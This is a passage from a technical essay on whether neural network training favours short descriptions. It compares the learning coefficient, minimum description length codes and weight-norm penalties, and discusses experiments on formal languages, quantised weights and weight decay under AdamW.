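Troiani and Murfet connect the learning coefficient to Solomonoff's universal prior. They construct a program that draws the weights of a given model at random and then generates data from them. It starts with a coarse region of weight space and narrows it as the data accumulate, so one fixed program works for every sample size n. The probability it assigns to any dataset is within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the Bayesian learner's. Since the universal prior includes this program, the data's code length under that prior is at most the free energy plus a constant for describing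 the model.

This is only an upper bound, and for some data the gap grows without limit. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability exactly 1/3, a model with one adjustable probability has a learning coefficient λ of 1/2, so specifying the probability takes about 10 bits after a million tosses and 15 after a billion. A program can instead contain the fraction 1/3, which takes a fixed number of bits. The learning coefficient therefore doesn't reflect whether a weight has a special value with a short description.

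### Compressing language models

The link to the minimum description length principle is closer. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-part code for singular models. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions that the model can produce. Each distribution gets a codeword whose length is −log of the share of weight space that comes within ε of it, so distributions with more room get shorter codewords. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, because a finer list would make distinctions that n examples can't justify. If the true distribution is in the model, the code's total length exceeds that of a code based on the true distribution by

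λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded term.

In a less formal argument, all d weights lie on a grid, and a grid cell may have the same volume as the region with excess loss below ε. Each weight then needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cell with the same volume doesn't necessarily fit inside the region. For example, if the loss is w₁², regardless of a second weight, and ε = 0.0001, matching the volumes gives a grid step of about 0.1. Rounding can then shift w₁ by up to about 0.05, which makes the loss about 25 times the permitted value.

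The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints from different stages of training. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They then found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. Separately, they estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, with low-loss weights more likely, and measuring how far the average loss rose:

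estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights)

β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. For a single weight w, this formula gives exactly 1/2 when the loss is w² and 1/4 when it is w⁴, if nothing else restricts the samples.

Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed more values. Over a large part of training the relation was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison (1 would be a perfect fit). Other loss limits gave similar results. The fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so part of the correlation may only reflect a shared trend. Urdshals and colleagues describe the relation as linear in bits in one place and in the number of values in another, but their formula predicts only that it is linear in bits.

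Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and estimates of it depend on the sampler's settings. The experiment therefore shows that two practical measures of complexity largely agree on these models, but not how many bits λ log₂ n would assign to them.

### Where the norm and the learning coefficient disagree

Musat's theorem considers increasingly large programs at a fixed weight precision. Watanabe's formula applies to a fixed network as the amount of data grows, so the required precision increases without limit. On a grid with a step of 1/4, the number of bits needed to specify a weight with loss w² stops growing at around 16 examples, when there is enough data to distinguish zero from its neighbours on the grid. After that, λ log₂ n no longer describes the number of bits needed.

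The two views also differ in what they count. The norm counts nonzero weights, whereas the learning coefficient counts directions in which the weights can't move without harm. A weight that the function doesn't need adds nothing to either, because it can be zero and can also vary. A weight that has to be zero also adds nothing to the norm, but it can add (1/2) log₂ n bits under the learning coefficient.

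Consider a network that fits its training data and has an extra block of 1,000 weights uᵢ, which read inputs unrelated to the answer. One further weight, s, can disconnect the block, which adds

(1 − s) · Σ uᵢxᵢ

to the network's output. If the inputs xᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess squared loss is (1 − s)² · Σ uᵢ². It vanishes if all the uᵢ are zero or if s is 1.

| | Block connected, s = 0 | Block disconnected, s = 1 |
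|---|---|---|
| Values allowed for the 1,000 weights | all zero | any |
| Fewest non-zero weights among these 1,001 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning coefficient | 500 | 1/2 |
| λ log₂ n for a million examples | about 9,970 bits | about 10 bits |

The norm favours the connected block, but the learning coefficient favours the disconnected one. The choice can affect predictions. If s also multiplies an input that was always zero in training, the two solutions will give different answers when that input is nonzero.

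This reversal occurs even when both views use the same prior. Under the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, the most probable setting has s = 0 and all the uᵢ at zero. But with a million examples, the region around s = 1 has roughly 10^3000 times as much posterior probability as the region around s = 0. The norm-based view therefore holds only if training ends near the minimum of the penalised loss, while the view based on the learning coefficient holds only if training behaves like a draw from the posterior.

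## The view that description length must be penalised directly

A network with a small norm or a high tolerance for error can still have a long description, so some researchers include its length in bits in the training objective. They argue that the usual penalties are poor proxies for description length, and that this is one reason trained networks learn approximations when exact solutions exist.

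### Noisy weights and printed weights

Hinton and van Camp wanted weights that need little precision to cost fewer bits. In their 1993 scheme, training learns a distribution β for each weight instead of a single value, and the network runs on weights drawn from these distributions. To transmit a network, the sender draws a value for each weight and encodes it with the prior α. The draw uses up random bits, which the sender can take from some other message. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, it can repeat the training, work out β and recover those bits. After this refund, the average cost of a weight is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between β and α. If β is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and α is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cost is

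( σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ² ) / (2 ln 2) bits

A weight with μ = 1 takes 6.6 bits to describe if σ is 0.01, but only 3.3 bits if σ can be 0.1. A weight that the network doesn't need can keep the prior distribution, which takes no bits. If σ is the same fixed number for every weight, only μ² varies, and the penalty is again weight decay.

In 1997, Schmidhuber searched for short programs that print the weights. A million weights that all equal 1 have a 1-norm of a million, but a program of a few dozen characters can print them. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes his measure as closely related to Levin complexity, meaning it penalised slow programs as well as long ones. Shaw and colleagues count his approach among the methods that are compelling in theory but haven't led to a practical training objective for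 large networks.

### A counter that training did not find

Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested the usual penalties on a task with a known perfect solution. Strings in the language aⁿbⁿ have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Their grammar adds each further pair with probability 0.7. A network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. The point where the a's stop is random, but after the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string exactly.

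They built a small LSTM by hand that is correct for strings of any length. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose memory cells have gates that control what goes in and out. One cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. The gates have to be almost completely open or shut, or the count would become inaccurate, so many of the weights are 127.

They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the initial weights, the norm penalty, dropout (randomly switching off units) and early stopping. The network that did best on validation data was trained with early stopping and no norm penalty. Its training strings had up to 21 a's, and it was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 its count had drifted so far that it accepted a string with one b too few.

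To measure description length, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The sign takes one bit, and the numerator and denominator each take 2d + 1 bits, where d is the number of binary digits, so 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. The weight 55/64 takes 29 bits, 10 more than the weight 127, although its square is only 0.74 and the square of 127 is 16,129. A small weight with many digits can therefore add a lot to the description length but very little to a norm penalty.

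The table gives the lowest value of each objective at or near three networks. The third network was trained without early stopping or a norm penalty.

| Objective | Hand-built | Best trained | Trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Loss + 0.1 × 1-norm | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Loss + 0.1 × squared 2-norm | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

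Only the MDL objective ranks the perfect network first, but the norm penalties were extremely strong. The loss is an average over roughly 5,400 predictions, so with a coefficient of 0.1, a weight of 1 adds as much to the objective as nearly 800 bits of total training loss. A network with all weights at zero would guess evenly among three symbols. Its loss would be 1.10 and its penalty zero, so both norm objectives would rank it above every network in the table.

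The hand-built network would still score worse under a weaker penalty, since the network in the last column has both a lower loss and a smaller norm. Some other perfect counter with smaller weights might score best if the penalty were weaker. Lan and colleagues accept that such a network could exist, though they think it unlikely that a norm penalty would select it.

They also moved the weights of the hand-built network in two random directions. Under the norm penalties, the objective was lowest at a worse network nearby, whereas under MDL it was lowest at the hand-built network itself. The MDL result is weak evidence, because almost any random step turns round weights into long fractions, so an incorrect network with round weights would probably have passed the test too.

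### Six languages

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six languages. Two of them, aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, require counting. Dyck-1 consists of balanced parentheses, and Dyck-2 of balanced parentheses and square brackets. The other two are nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

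The networks are recurrent, and their units can be connected in any way and use different activation functions. Their code covers the units, connections and activation functions as well as the weights. For each language, the search started from a "golden" network that predicts the true probabilities. Abudy and colleagues built the golden networks for the sums and the English fragment by hand. The one for Dyck-1 came from a search that minimised description length, so it is not surprising that the MDL objective left it almost unchanged.

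The search was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the versions that score better. It ran 500 populations of 500 networks for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours. In the first experiment both wiring and weights could change, and in the second only weights and biases could. The table shows the percentage by which each selected network's test loss exceeds the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means that the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. This makes the true loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zero with 10⁻¹⁰ to get a finite number.

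| Language | Free wiring: MDL | Free wiring: 1-norm | Free wiring: squared 2-norm | Fixed wiring: MDL | Fixed wiring: 1-norm | Fixed wiring: squared 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2* | 11.4* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5* | 10.7* | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1* | 21.3* | 0.0 | 2.8* | 11.2* |
| Sums | −0.4 | 1.0* | 1.4* | 0.1 | 0.4* | 5.1* |
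| English fragment | 2.0* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 0.8 | 12.7* | 39.3* |

The norm penalties did not prevent overfitting. For Dyck-2 with free wiring, the network selected with the squared 2-norm fitted the training strings 5.9% better than the true grammar does, and the test strings 21.3% worse. With fixed wiring, the differences on the two counting languages almost disappeared.

MDL did better overall, but it didn't always keep the perfect network. For Dyck-2 it replaced a golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. This saved 252 bits of description and worsened the fit to the training data by only about 9 bits, but the test loss rose by 2%. For the English fragment it cut the description from 870 bits to 414, and the new network gives zero probability to something the grammar allows. The training set had only 500 strings, so a rule that rarely matters in them may take more bits to describe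 than it saves in fit. The claim by Abudy and colleagues that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is therefore too strong for these two languages.

In a third experiment they used gradient descent with a penalty coefficient of 1, again starting from golden networks. They had to leave out MDL because the length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes and has no useful gradient. On Dyck-1, the excess test loss rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with the 1-norm, 4.4% with the squared 2-norm, and only 1.0% with no penalty. The penalties also did more harm than training without one on both counting languages.

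Some drift of this kind is unavoidable when weights can change continuously. If a network minimises the loss exactly, shrinking its weights by a small fraction s raises the loss only in proportion to s², but lowers the penalty in proportion to s. A small enough shrinkage therefore always improves the penalised objective, whatever the coefficient. This argument doesn't apply to weights on a fixed grid, because they can't shrink by arbitrarily small amounts.

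### Whether the experiments contradict Musat's theorem

Musat proves that the smallest norm over all architectures tracks program length when the weights lie on a fixed grid and the programs are long. The corresponding result for training objectives also requires a calibrated penalty. The experiments differ on several of these conditions, and the results for aⁿbⁿ with free wiring suggest which one matters most.

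| Network | Description, bits | 1-norm | Squared 2-norm | Training data, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 139 | 7.00 | 15.00 | 1,531.8 |
| Selected with the 1-norm | 460 | 5.46 | 10.54 | 1,498.1 |
| Selected with the squared 2-norm | 600 | 5.52 | 2.92 | 1,514.7 |

Both selected networks have smaller norms than the golden network and fit the training data better, so the golden network has a higher regularised loss at every positive coefficient. The same is true for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the sums and the English fragment. Calibration alone can't explain these four results.

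If weights can be fractions, a network can have a small norm but a long description. The last network in the table must have at least 11 non-zero weights, because the square of its 1-norm divided by the square of its 2-norm is 10.4, and this ratio can't exceed the number of non-zero weights. Many of these weights must be small fractions, which add little to the norm but take many bits to write down. If weights had to be whole numbers, 11 non-zero weights would have a 1-norm of at least 11, compared with 7 for the golden network.

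The coefficient also matters for the two Dyck languages. The network that the 1-norm selected for Dyck-1 has a norm of 25.63, against 7.00 for the golden network, and encodes the training data in 56 fewer bits, so any coefficient above about 3 bits per unit of norm would have ranked the golden network higher. For Dyck-2 the threshold is about 13 bits. Musat's calibrated coefficient for a grid with a step of 1 would be roughly 11 bits in both cases, which is enough for Dyck-1 but not quite for Dyck-2. With free fractions, though, a stronger penalty might have led the search to another network with smaller weights.

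The choice between one architecture and all of them seems to matter less. In most cases, the norm penalties did more damage when the wiring was free, which is closer to the theorem's minimum over all architectures.

The experiments therefore don't contradict the theorem, and the lack of a grid explains most of the result. This fits with Mingard's ternary networks, in which weight decay did lead to the shortest formula for small parities. But the theorem wouldn't have predicted the winner on a grid either, because the golden networks take only 113 to 967 bits and the theorem isn't informative about programs this short. The obvious test is to repeat the search by Abudy and colleagues with every weight on a coarse grid, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

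### Codes that are optimal in the limit

The fraction code is one of many possible codes, and the choice affects the outcome. For Dyck-2, the networks could use the remainder after division by 3 as a ready-made activation function. The same network would have a longer description under a code that required this function to be built from simpler parts. Shaw and colleagues ask whether some code for a network's weights is safe to use regardless of which regularities the data contain.

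They call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. A code meets this condition if, for every computable function f, at least one setting of the weights that computes f has a codeword no longer than K(f) plus a constant. The shortest total length is then

min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f) ]

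up to a constant. Other weight settings for the same function may have extremely long codewords, since the minimum ignores them. A universal code may therefore be useless for comparing networks that someone trained with a different objective.

No finite transformer can run every program, so Shaw and colleagues define a family of codes, one for each limit on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if each code does as well as the best program within its limits, up to a constant shared by all the codes. As the limits grow, the shortest total length approaches that of a universal code.

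Their proof that such families exist for transformers uses ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. They put extra "prompt" tokens before the input. Each of these tokens has its own embedding, the vector of weights that represents it, and one coordinate of this vector stores one program bit as 1 or −1. The other weights simulate a Turing machine that reads the program from these tokens. All layers share their weights and each layer carries out one step, so a longer running time needs more layers but no more weights. The prior assigns probability 2^(−|z|) to the compiled network for a program of |z| bits, and zero to every other network.

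That prior is enough for an existence proof but useless for training, because it rules out almost every network that gradient descent would pass through. Shaw and colleagues therefore also analyse a smooth objective, which combines Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights with a different prior. This prior is an adaptive mixture of Gaussians, meaning that training also adjusts their means, widths and proportions.

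A single program bit, stored as the sign of one weight, shows why the mixture is necessary. If the prior is one Gaussian centred on zero, the sign is reliable only when the weight's own distribution is narrow and well away from zero. By the KL formula, getting the sign right 99.9% of the time takes a minimum of about 1.7 bits, and an error rate of one in a million takes about 2.3 bits. A program of a million bits would then take about 2.3 million bits and still contain one error on average. If the prior is instead a mixture of two very narrow peaks at −1 and 1, each program bit takes one bit and errors practically disappear.

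Prompt tokens beyond the end of the program can keep the prior distribution, so they add no bits. The description length of the whole network is then |z| bits plus a constant. The constant includes the description of the mixtures, which stays small because large groups of weights share a mixture.

A simpler method comes close to this. If we round the weights to a few values, try different prompt lengths and share weights between layers, the description takes at most |z| + log₂ R bits plus a constant, where R is the maximum number of prompt tokens. When R is a million, log₂ R is about 20 bits.

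Shaw and colleagues get a much worse bound if the program is stored in the MLP weights instead of the prompt. The matrices in their construction grow with the square of the program's length, and so does the description under the compression methods they consider. Musat's row-by-row code avoids this by listing only the non-zero entries. With his way of storing the program, the leading term of the description is again |z| bits.

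### A good solution that optimisers miss

Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture objective on parity. They trained transformers both from random weights and from a solution they had constructed by hand using ALTA, then measured accuracy on sequences longer than those in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
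|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss alone | not applicable | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Mixture objective | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Mixture objective | 870 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution scores much better on the objective than the one that training found, and its description is about 3,200 times shorter. The failure therefore lies with the optimiser. But the experiment doesn't show that the hand-built network minimises the objective, and a network with an even shorter description might generalise less well.

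To find out what goes wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. Training from random weights again missed the good solution. The mixture had collapsed into a single peak, whereas the hand-built solution uses several narrow ones. The collapse removes the feature that lets program bits be encoded with a short description. They suggest looking for training procedures that prevent the collapse, or for other asymptotically optimal codes that are easier to minimise.

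### The reply in favour of weight decay

Musat replies that minimising the norm already strongly favours short programs, though he thinks more efficient ways to minimise complexity would be valuable. Weight decay takes one multiplication per weight at each training step and works with any gradient-based optimiser. Each genetic search by Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to two days, on networks whose perfect versions can be described in less than 1,000 bits. The mixture objective has gradients, but standard optimisers couldn't minimise it even for parity.

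In theory, weight decay is also optimal in the limit if its coefficient is calibrated to grow with the logarithm of the total description length. The ratio of the description length of the network that minimises the penalised loss to the shortest possible description length then tends to 1. This guarantee is weaker than the one Shaw and colleagues prove, which keeps the excess below a fixed constant. An excess of 1% is 10,000 bits when the optimum is a million bits, and 10 million bits when it is a billion. Both guarantees concern the global minimum, so the fact that weight decay takes less compute is an advantage only if training gets closer to the minimum with it than with the mixture objective.

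## Whether the precision used in training meets the theorem's condition

The networks that Abudy and colleagues evolved could have a small norm but a long description because their weights could be any fraction. In May, Musat argued that ordinary training doesn't have this problem, since hardware stores weights in finite formats such as 8-bit integers or bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format. On this view, the bound applies "wherever neural networks are trained or deployed on real hardware".

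A finite format is enough for the counting half of the proof. But the norm is informative about programs of realistic length only if every non-zero weight adds a noticeable amount to it. The penalty must also act on the weights that the network computes with. Common formats and training methods often violate one of these conditions.

### How much one weight can hold

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, built a recurrent network of about 1,000 units that can recognise any set of strings, including sets that no program can recognise, if one of its weights has the right real value. For every input length, some Boolean circuit gives the right answers. They encode all these circuits, one after another, as an infinite sequence of even digits and use it as the base-9 expansion of the weight. Multiplying the weight by 9 gives the first digit plus a remainder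 between 0 and 1. Because every digit is even, there are gaps between the possible ranges of the product, which let continuous units extract the digit. The network repeats this on the remainder until it reaches the circuit for the current input length, then evaluates that circuit.

Every such expansion begins with an 8, so the weight lies between 8/9 and 1. The other weights are the same for every set of strings, so the 1-norms of two such networks differ by at most 1/9. This holds even if one network recognises the strings of even length and the other solves a problem that no program can solve, for which K is infinite.

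When a network runs for T steps, the number of leading digits of each weight that can affect the result is proportional to T. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, use this fact to relate what a network can compute to the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights. Their networks have only a finite memory with integer weights and are equivalent to Turing machines with rational weights. With real weights, they can recognise more sets in polynomial time as the digits become harder to compress. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) extends this hierarchy to networks whose weights change over time and to networks that use random choices.

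The number of real weights doesn't matter here, because one weight can hold the interleaved digits of several others. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes the hierarchy as one in which two real-valued neurons can do more than one neuron can. The interleaving step in the proof by Balcázar and colleagues rules this out, apart from a polynomial slowdown.

Rational weights exclude the non-computable cases, but as Musat pointed out in May, a fraction of limited magnitude can still have a numerator and denominator of any length. One universal network could therefore read any program from a single weight between 0 and 1, so its norm would stay below the same constant for every computable function.

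Analog hardware can't exploit this in practice, because its components are noisy. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, show that recurrent networks with such noise at every unit cannot recognise many of the languages that a machine with finite memory can. They also show how to build networks without loops that withstand the noise. Digital circuits avoid this problem by restoring each value to one of a finite set, so a real network that runs for many steps will store its values in a finite format anyway.

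### Whether the choice of norm matters

If a network has W non-zero weights on a grid with step δ and maximum M, then

δᵖ W ≤ ‖w‖ₚᵖ ≤ Mᵖ W

The May version concludes from this that all the norms measure the non-zero count, up to a constant. For the squared 2-norm, the constant is M²/δ², which is 1 for ternary weights, 49 for 4-bit integers between −7 and 7, and 16,129 for 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. For the 1-norm, the constants for the same three formats are 1, 7 and 127.

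Factors of this size are large enough to reverse a ranking. Take two networks with 8-bit integer weights that fit the data equally well:

| Network | Non-zero count | 1-norm | Squared 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights of size 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 weights of size 8 | 100 | 800 | 6,400 |

A penalty on the count or the 1-norm favours the second network, but weight decay favours the first.

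Musat also wrote in May that the constants in his bounds grow only with the number of bits per weight. This is true of the bounds on the non-zero count, but in the p-norm version one bound has an extra factor of Mᵖ and the other a factor of 1/δᵖ, so the gap between them grows exponentially with the number of bits. The May version makes a related mistake when it predicts that the squared 2-norm tracks the non-zero count exactly in 4-bit and 8-bit networks, which is true only for ternary weights.

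The November theorem supports the claim better. Its limit is the same for every p because the construction stores the program in weights of the smallest size, δ. The theorem also implies that nearly all non-zero weights in a minimum-norm network must be ±δ once the program is long enough. The network needs about K / log₂ K non-zero weights, and even at size δ these account for the whole norm in the limit. Each weight of size 2δ or more would add at least another δᵖ, so only a vanishing share of the weights can be that large.

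Trained weights are usually not confined to 0 and ±1. Suppose they follow a Gaussian distribution and we round them to 8-bit integers, scaled so that 127 corresponds to four standard deviations. Only about 1.3% of them become 0 and 2.5% become ±1. The squared 2-norm is then about 1,000 times the non-zero count, so neither is a good proxy for the other in such a network. The choice of norm matters unless the norm is at its minimum and the program is very long.

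### A finer grid hides the program

The k entries that store an n-bit program in Musat's b × b matrix add δᵖk to the p-th power of the norm. The circuit that reads the matrix uses pointers that must not weaken from pass to pass, and most of the circuit's weights don't shrink as the grid gets finer. The November bound allows up to 9b + 9 for these weights.

For a program of a million bits, b is 2,518 and k is 375,297. The table shows the resulting squared 2-norm, excluding the simulated machine. The limit is δ²n / log₂ n, which the norm should approach according to the theorem.

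| Grid step δ | Stored program, δ²k | Reading circuit, up to | Limit | Total ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 23,456 | 22,671 | 3,136 | 15 |
| 1/16 | 1,466 | 22,671 | 196 | 120 |
| 1/64 | 92 | 22,671 | 12 | 1,900 |
| 1/256 | 5.7 | 22,671 | 0.77 | 30,000 |

At a precision step of 1/256, the stored program contributes about 6 to a norm of about 23,000, and the circuit that reads it contributes the rest. A penalty on this norm would barely depend on the program's content.

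The 1-norm does better on the same grid. With δ = 1/256, the stored program adds 1,466 and the limit is 196, the same figures as for the squared 2-norm at a step of 1/16. At this size, the excess over the limit is a factor of 120 with the 1-norm and 30,000 with the squared 2-norm.

Connecting the reader to the simulated machine also adds more to the squared norm as δ shrinks. The reader outputs a program bit as 0 or δ, but the machine needs 0 or 1. Musat converts δ to 1 by repeating a connection 1/δ times and adding up the copies. For δ = 1/256, the 256 copies add several hundred to the squared norm, however short the program is.

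The proof uses a poor matrix size for this precision. With the smallest square matrix that can hold a million bits, which has a side of 1,001, the entries add about 7 to the total and the reading circuit adds up to 9,018. The total falls by more than half but is still about 12,000 times the limit. With the proof's formula for b, the reading circuit would add more to the total than the stored program does until the program is roughly 2^590,000 bits long. With the best b for each length, the total comes within a factor of two of the limit at around 2^108 bits, which is far more than any computer could store.

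These numbers are upper bounds on the minimum, because a reading circuit with a smaller norm may exist. The lower bound comes from the counting argument, which for a program of a million bits requires at most about 62,700 non-zero weights. At a step of 1/256, those weights may add only about 0.96 to the squared norm, so the minimum squared norm is only known to lie between about 1 and about 9,000. A second function is certain to have a larger minimum norm than the first only if its program is about 17 billion bits long, compared with 2.8 million bits for ternary weights.

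The theorem holds for any fixed δ, but it is informative only for longer programs. If the program is fixed and δ approaches zero, the penalty for storing the program vanishes, as it does with real weights.

### Floating-point weights

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a few significant digits and an exponent. Bfloat16 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction, so a weight holds at most 16 bits and the counting argument applies. But within the format's normal range, a non-zero weight can be as small as about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which adds only about 10⁻⁷⁶ to the squared norm.

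A network could store a program in such weights while adding almost nothing to its squared norm. The 375,297 entries of the matrix above would together add about 5 × 10⁻⁷¹. To use a bit, the network would have to amplify it by a factor of 2^126, for instance by doubling it 126 times. The weights that do this add about 500 to the squared norm, but the network reads one bit at a time, so it needs only one such amplifier for the whole program.

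The November theorem technically covers bfloat16. All bfloat16 values are multiples of a step of 2^(−133), and the format can represent both that step and 1, the two sizes the construction relies on. But at that step, even with the smallest matrix, the stored program outweighs the circuit that reads it only when the program is longer than roughly 2^540 bits.

For floating-point networks, the theorem doesn't establish that a small norm means a short program, because a network could store information in weights of 10⁻³⁸, which add almost nothing to the norm. Such networks are contrived, and it's unclear whether training would ever produce one. An ordinary loss function doesn't reward a network for moving its information into weights that small, and gradients through them would be hard to use.

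Rounding the intermediate values is less of a concern. Musat computes them exactly in the November version, but clips and rounds them in the May version. A program that simulates the network can reproduce any fixed rounding rule by adding a constant to its length, so the counting half of the proof still holds. The other half would need checking for a given format, but its construction mostly uses zeros, ones and multiples of δ, which most formats represent exactly.

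### The master copy

A coarse grid makes the norm more informative, but it also interferes with weight decay. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay strength is 0.1. One step of decay then changes a weight of 1 to 0.99997. The next bfloat16 value below 1 is about 0.996, so rounding returns the weight to 1 after every step. A grid with a spacing of 1/256 would also erase most updates from the Adam optimiser, since they typically move a weight by about 0.0003 at this learning rate and rounding removes any change below 0.002.

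Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping two versions of each weight. The network computes with the low-precision version, while the optimiser updates a more precise master copy, usually in 32 bits, and rounds it again for the next step. Small changes can then accumulate in the master copy until they alter the rounded weight. Stochastic rounding is the alternative. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. On the grid with a spacing of 1/256, each decay update would then have about a 0.8% chance of lowering a weight of 1 by 1/256.

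With a master copy, the penalty applies to numbers that are almost continuous, while the function depends only on their rounded values. The theorem can still hold, for example if the grid is fixed and each master weight rounds to the nearest multiple of δ. Unneeded weights can then shrink to zero, but a weight that must round to δ can shrink only to about δ/2, because below that it would round to zero and change the function. Every master weight that rounds to a non-zero value therefore adds at least (δ/2)ᵖ to the penalty, and the proof works with δ/2 in place of δ.

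The argument fails if the grid moves with the weights. Many low-precision methods store integers together with a scale factor, which they recompute from the current weights. Halving all the master weights in a group then halves the scale factor and leaves the integers unchanged. Other parameters, such as the gains in normalisation layers, can often compensate for the change in scale, so the norm can fall without any weight becoming zero or the function changing.

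### Eight bits, four bits and ternary weights

Large training runs have moved to lower precision, but they generally keep a master copy of the weights in higher precision. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with most matrix multiplications in 8-bit floating point, while the optimiser held the weights in 32 bits. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit floating-point format called NVFP4, and reported losses and accuracy comparable to an 8-bit run. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so the grid of representable values differs between blocks and changes during training. Other models run in 4 or 8 bits only because someone rounded their weights after training, so the weight penalty acted before there was a coarse grid.

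Ternary language models come closest to the theorem's simplest case. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with about 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens. During training, it divides the master weights in each matrix by their average absolute value, then rounds them to −1, 0 or 1. A weight becomes zero if its absolute value is less than half the average. If the master weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, about 31% of them become zero, whatever the width of the distribution.

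Uniform shrinkage therefore has no direct effect on the number of zeros in such a model. Decay can still have an indirect effect, because gradients counteract it for some weights and not others, and the others fall below the threshold. But decay does not penalise the non-zero count in the theorem. The BitNet researchers switched decay off for the later part of training. They interpret the size of a master weight as the confidence in its ternary value, and strong decay makes the values flip more often.

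Evidence that lower precision itself changes generalisation is thin. Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), found that training a language model with fewer bits per weight raises its loss much as using fewer weights would. This result measures a loss of capacity, and because the models saw most of their text only once, it provides little evidence about whether a network prefers a general rule to memorised examples. The guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from lower precision, since it requires fewer examples when each weight has fewer bits, but it concerns random sampling and does not include a penalty.

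For sparsity, the best evidence still comes from Mingard's small ternary networks, where the penalty acted directly on the weights, without a master copy or a changing scale.

Musat predicted in May that quantisation would strengthen the bias towards short programs, and proposed training that combines low precision with a preference for zeros. A fair test would keep the scale factor fixed, so that shrinking a master weight can turn it into a zero. It would also compare several grid steps on tasks whose shortest programs are roughly known. If the prediction is right, coarser grids should help more on the tasks with short programs, after allowing for the network's loss of capacity. No such experiment appears to have been published.

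## Whether training with weight decay finds short descriptions

Even on a fixed, coarse grid, Musat's theorem describes only the network with the smallest norm, and training may stop far from it. Musat lists this as a limitation in the November version, since his main results cover global optima but not training dynamics. Whether these results apply to trained networks depends on which quantity weight decay reduces and how far training reduces it.

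### What decay limits in AdamW and Muon

Weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the squared 2-norm only under plain gradient descent. Most language models train with AdamW, whose step is

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − ηu

where u is a recent average of the weight's gradient divided by the gradient's recent typical size. It usually lies between −1 and 1. If u stayed at −1, the weight would grow until the decay ηλw cancelled the step η, which happens at w = 1/λ. Decay therefore puts a limit on the largest weight. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a version of this for training without random batches. If AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for minimising the loss with no weight above 1/λ in absolute value.

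With the usual decay of 0.1, the limit is 10, but few weights in a language model come near it. In practice, noise and decay balance at a much lower level. If successive gradients are nearly independent, each random step adds about η² to a weight's mean square, while decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of that mean square. The mean square therefore settles near η/(2λ). For η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.04.

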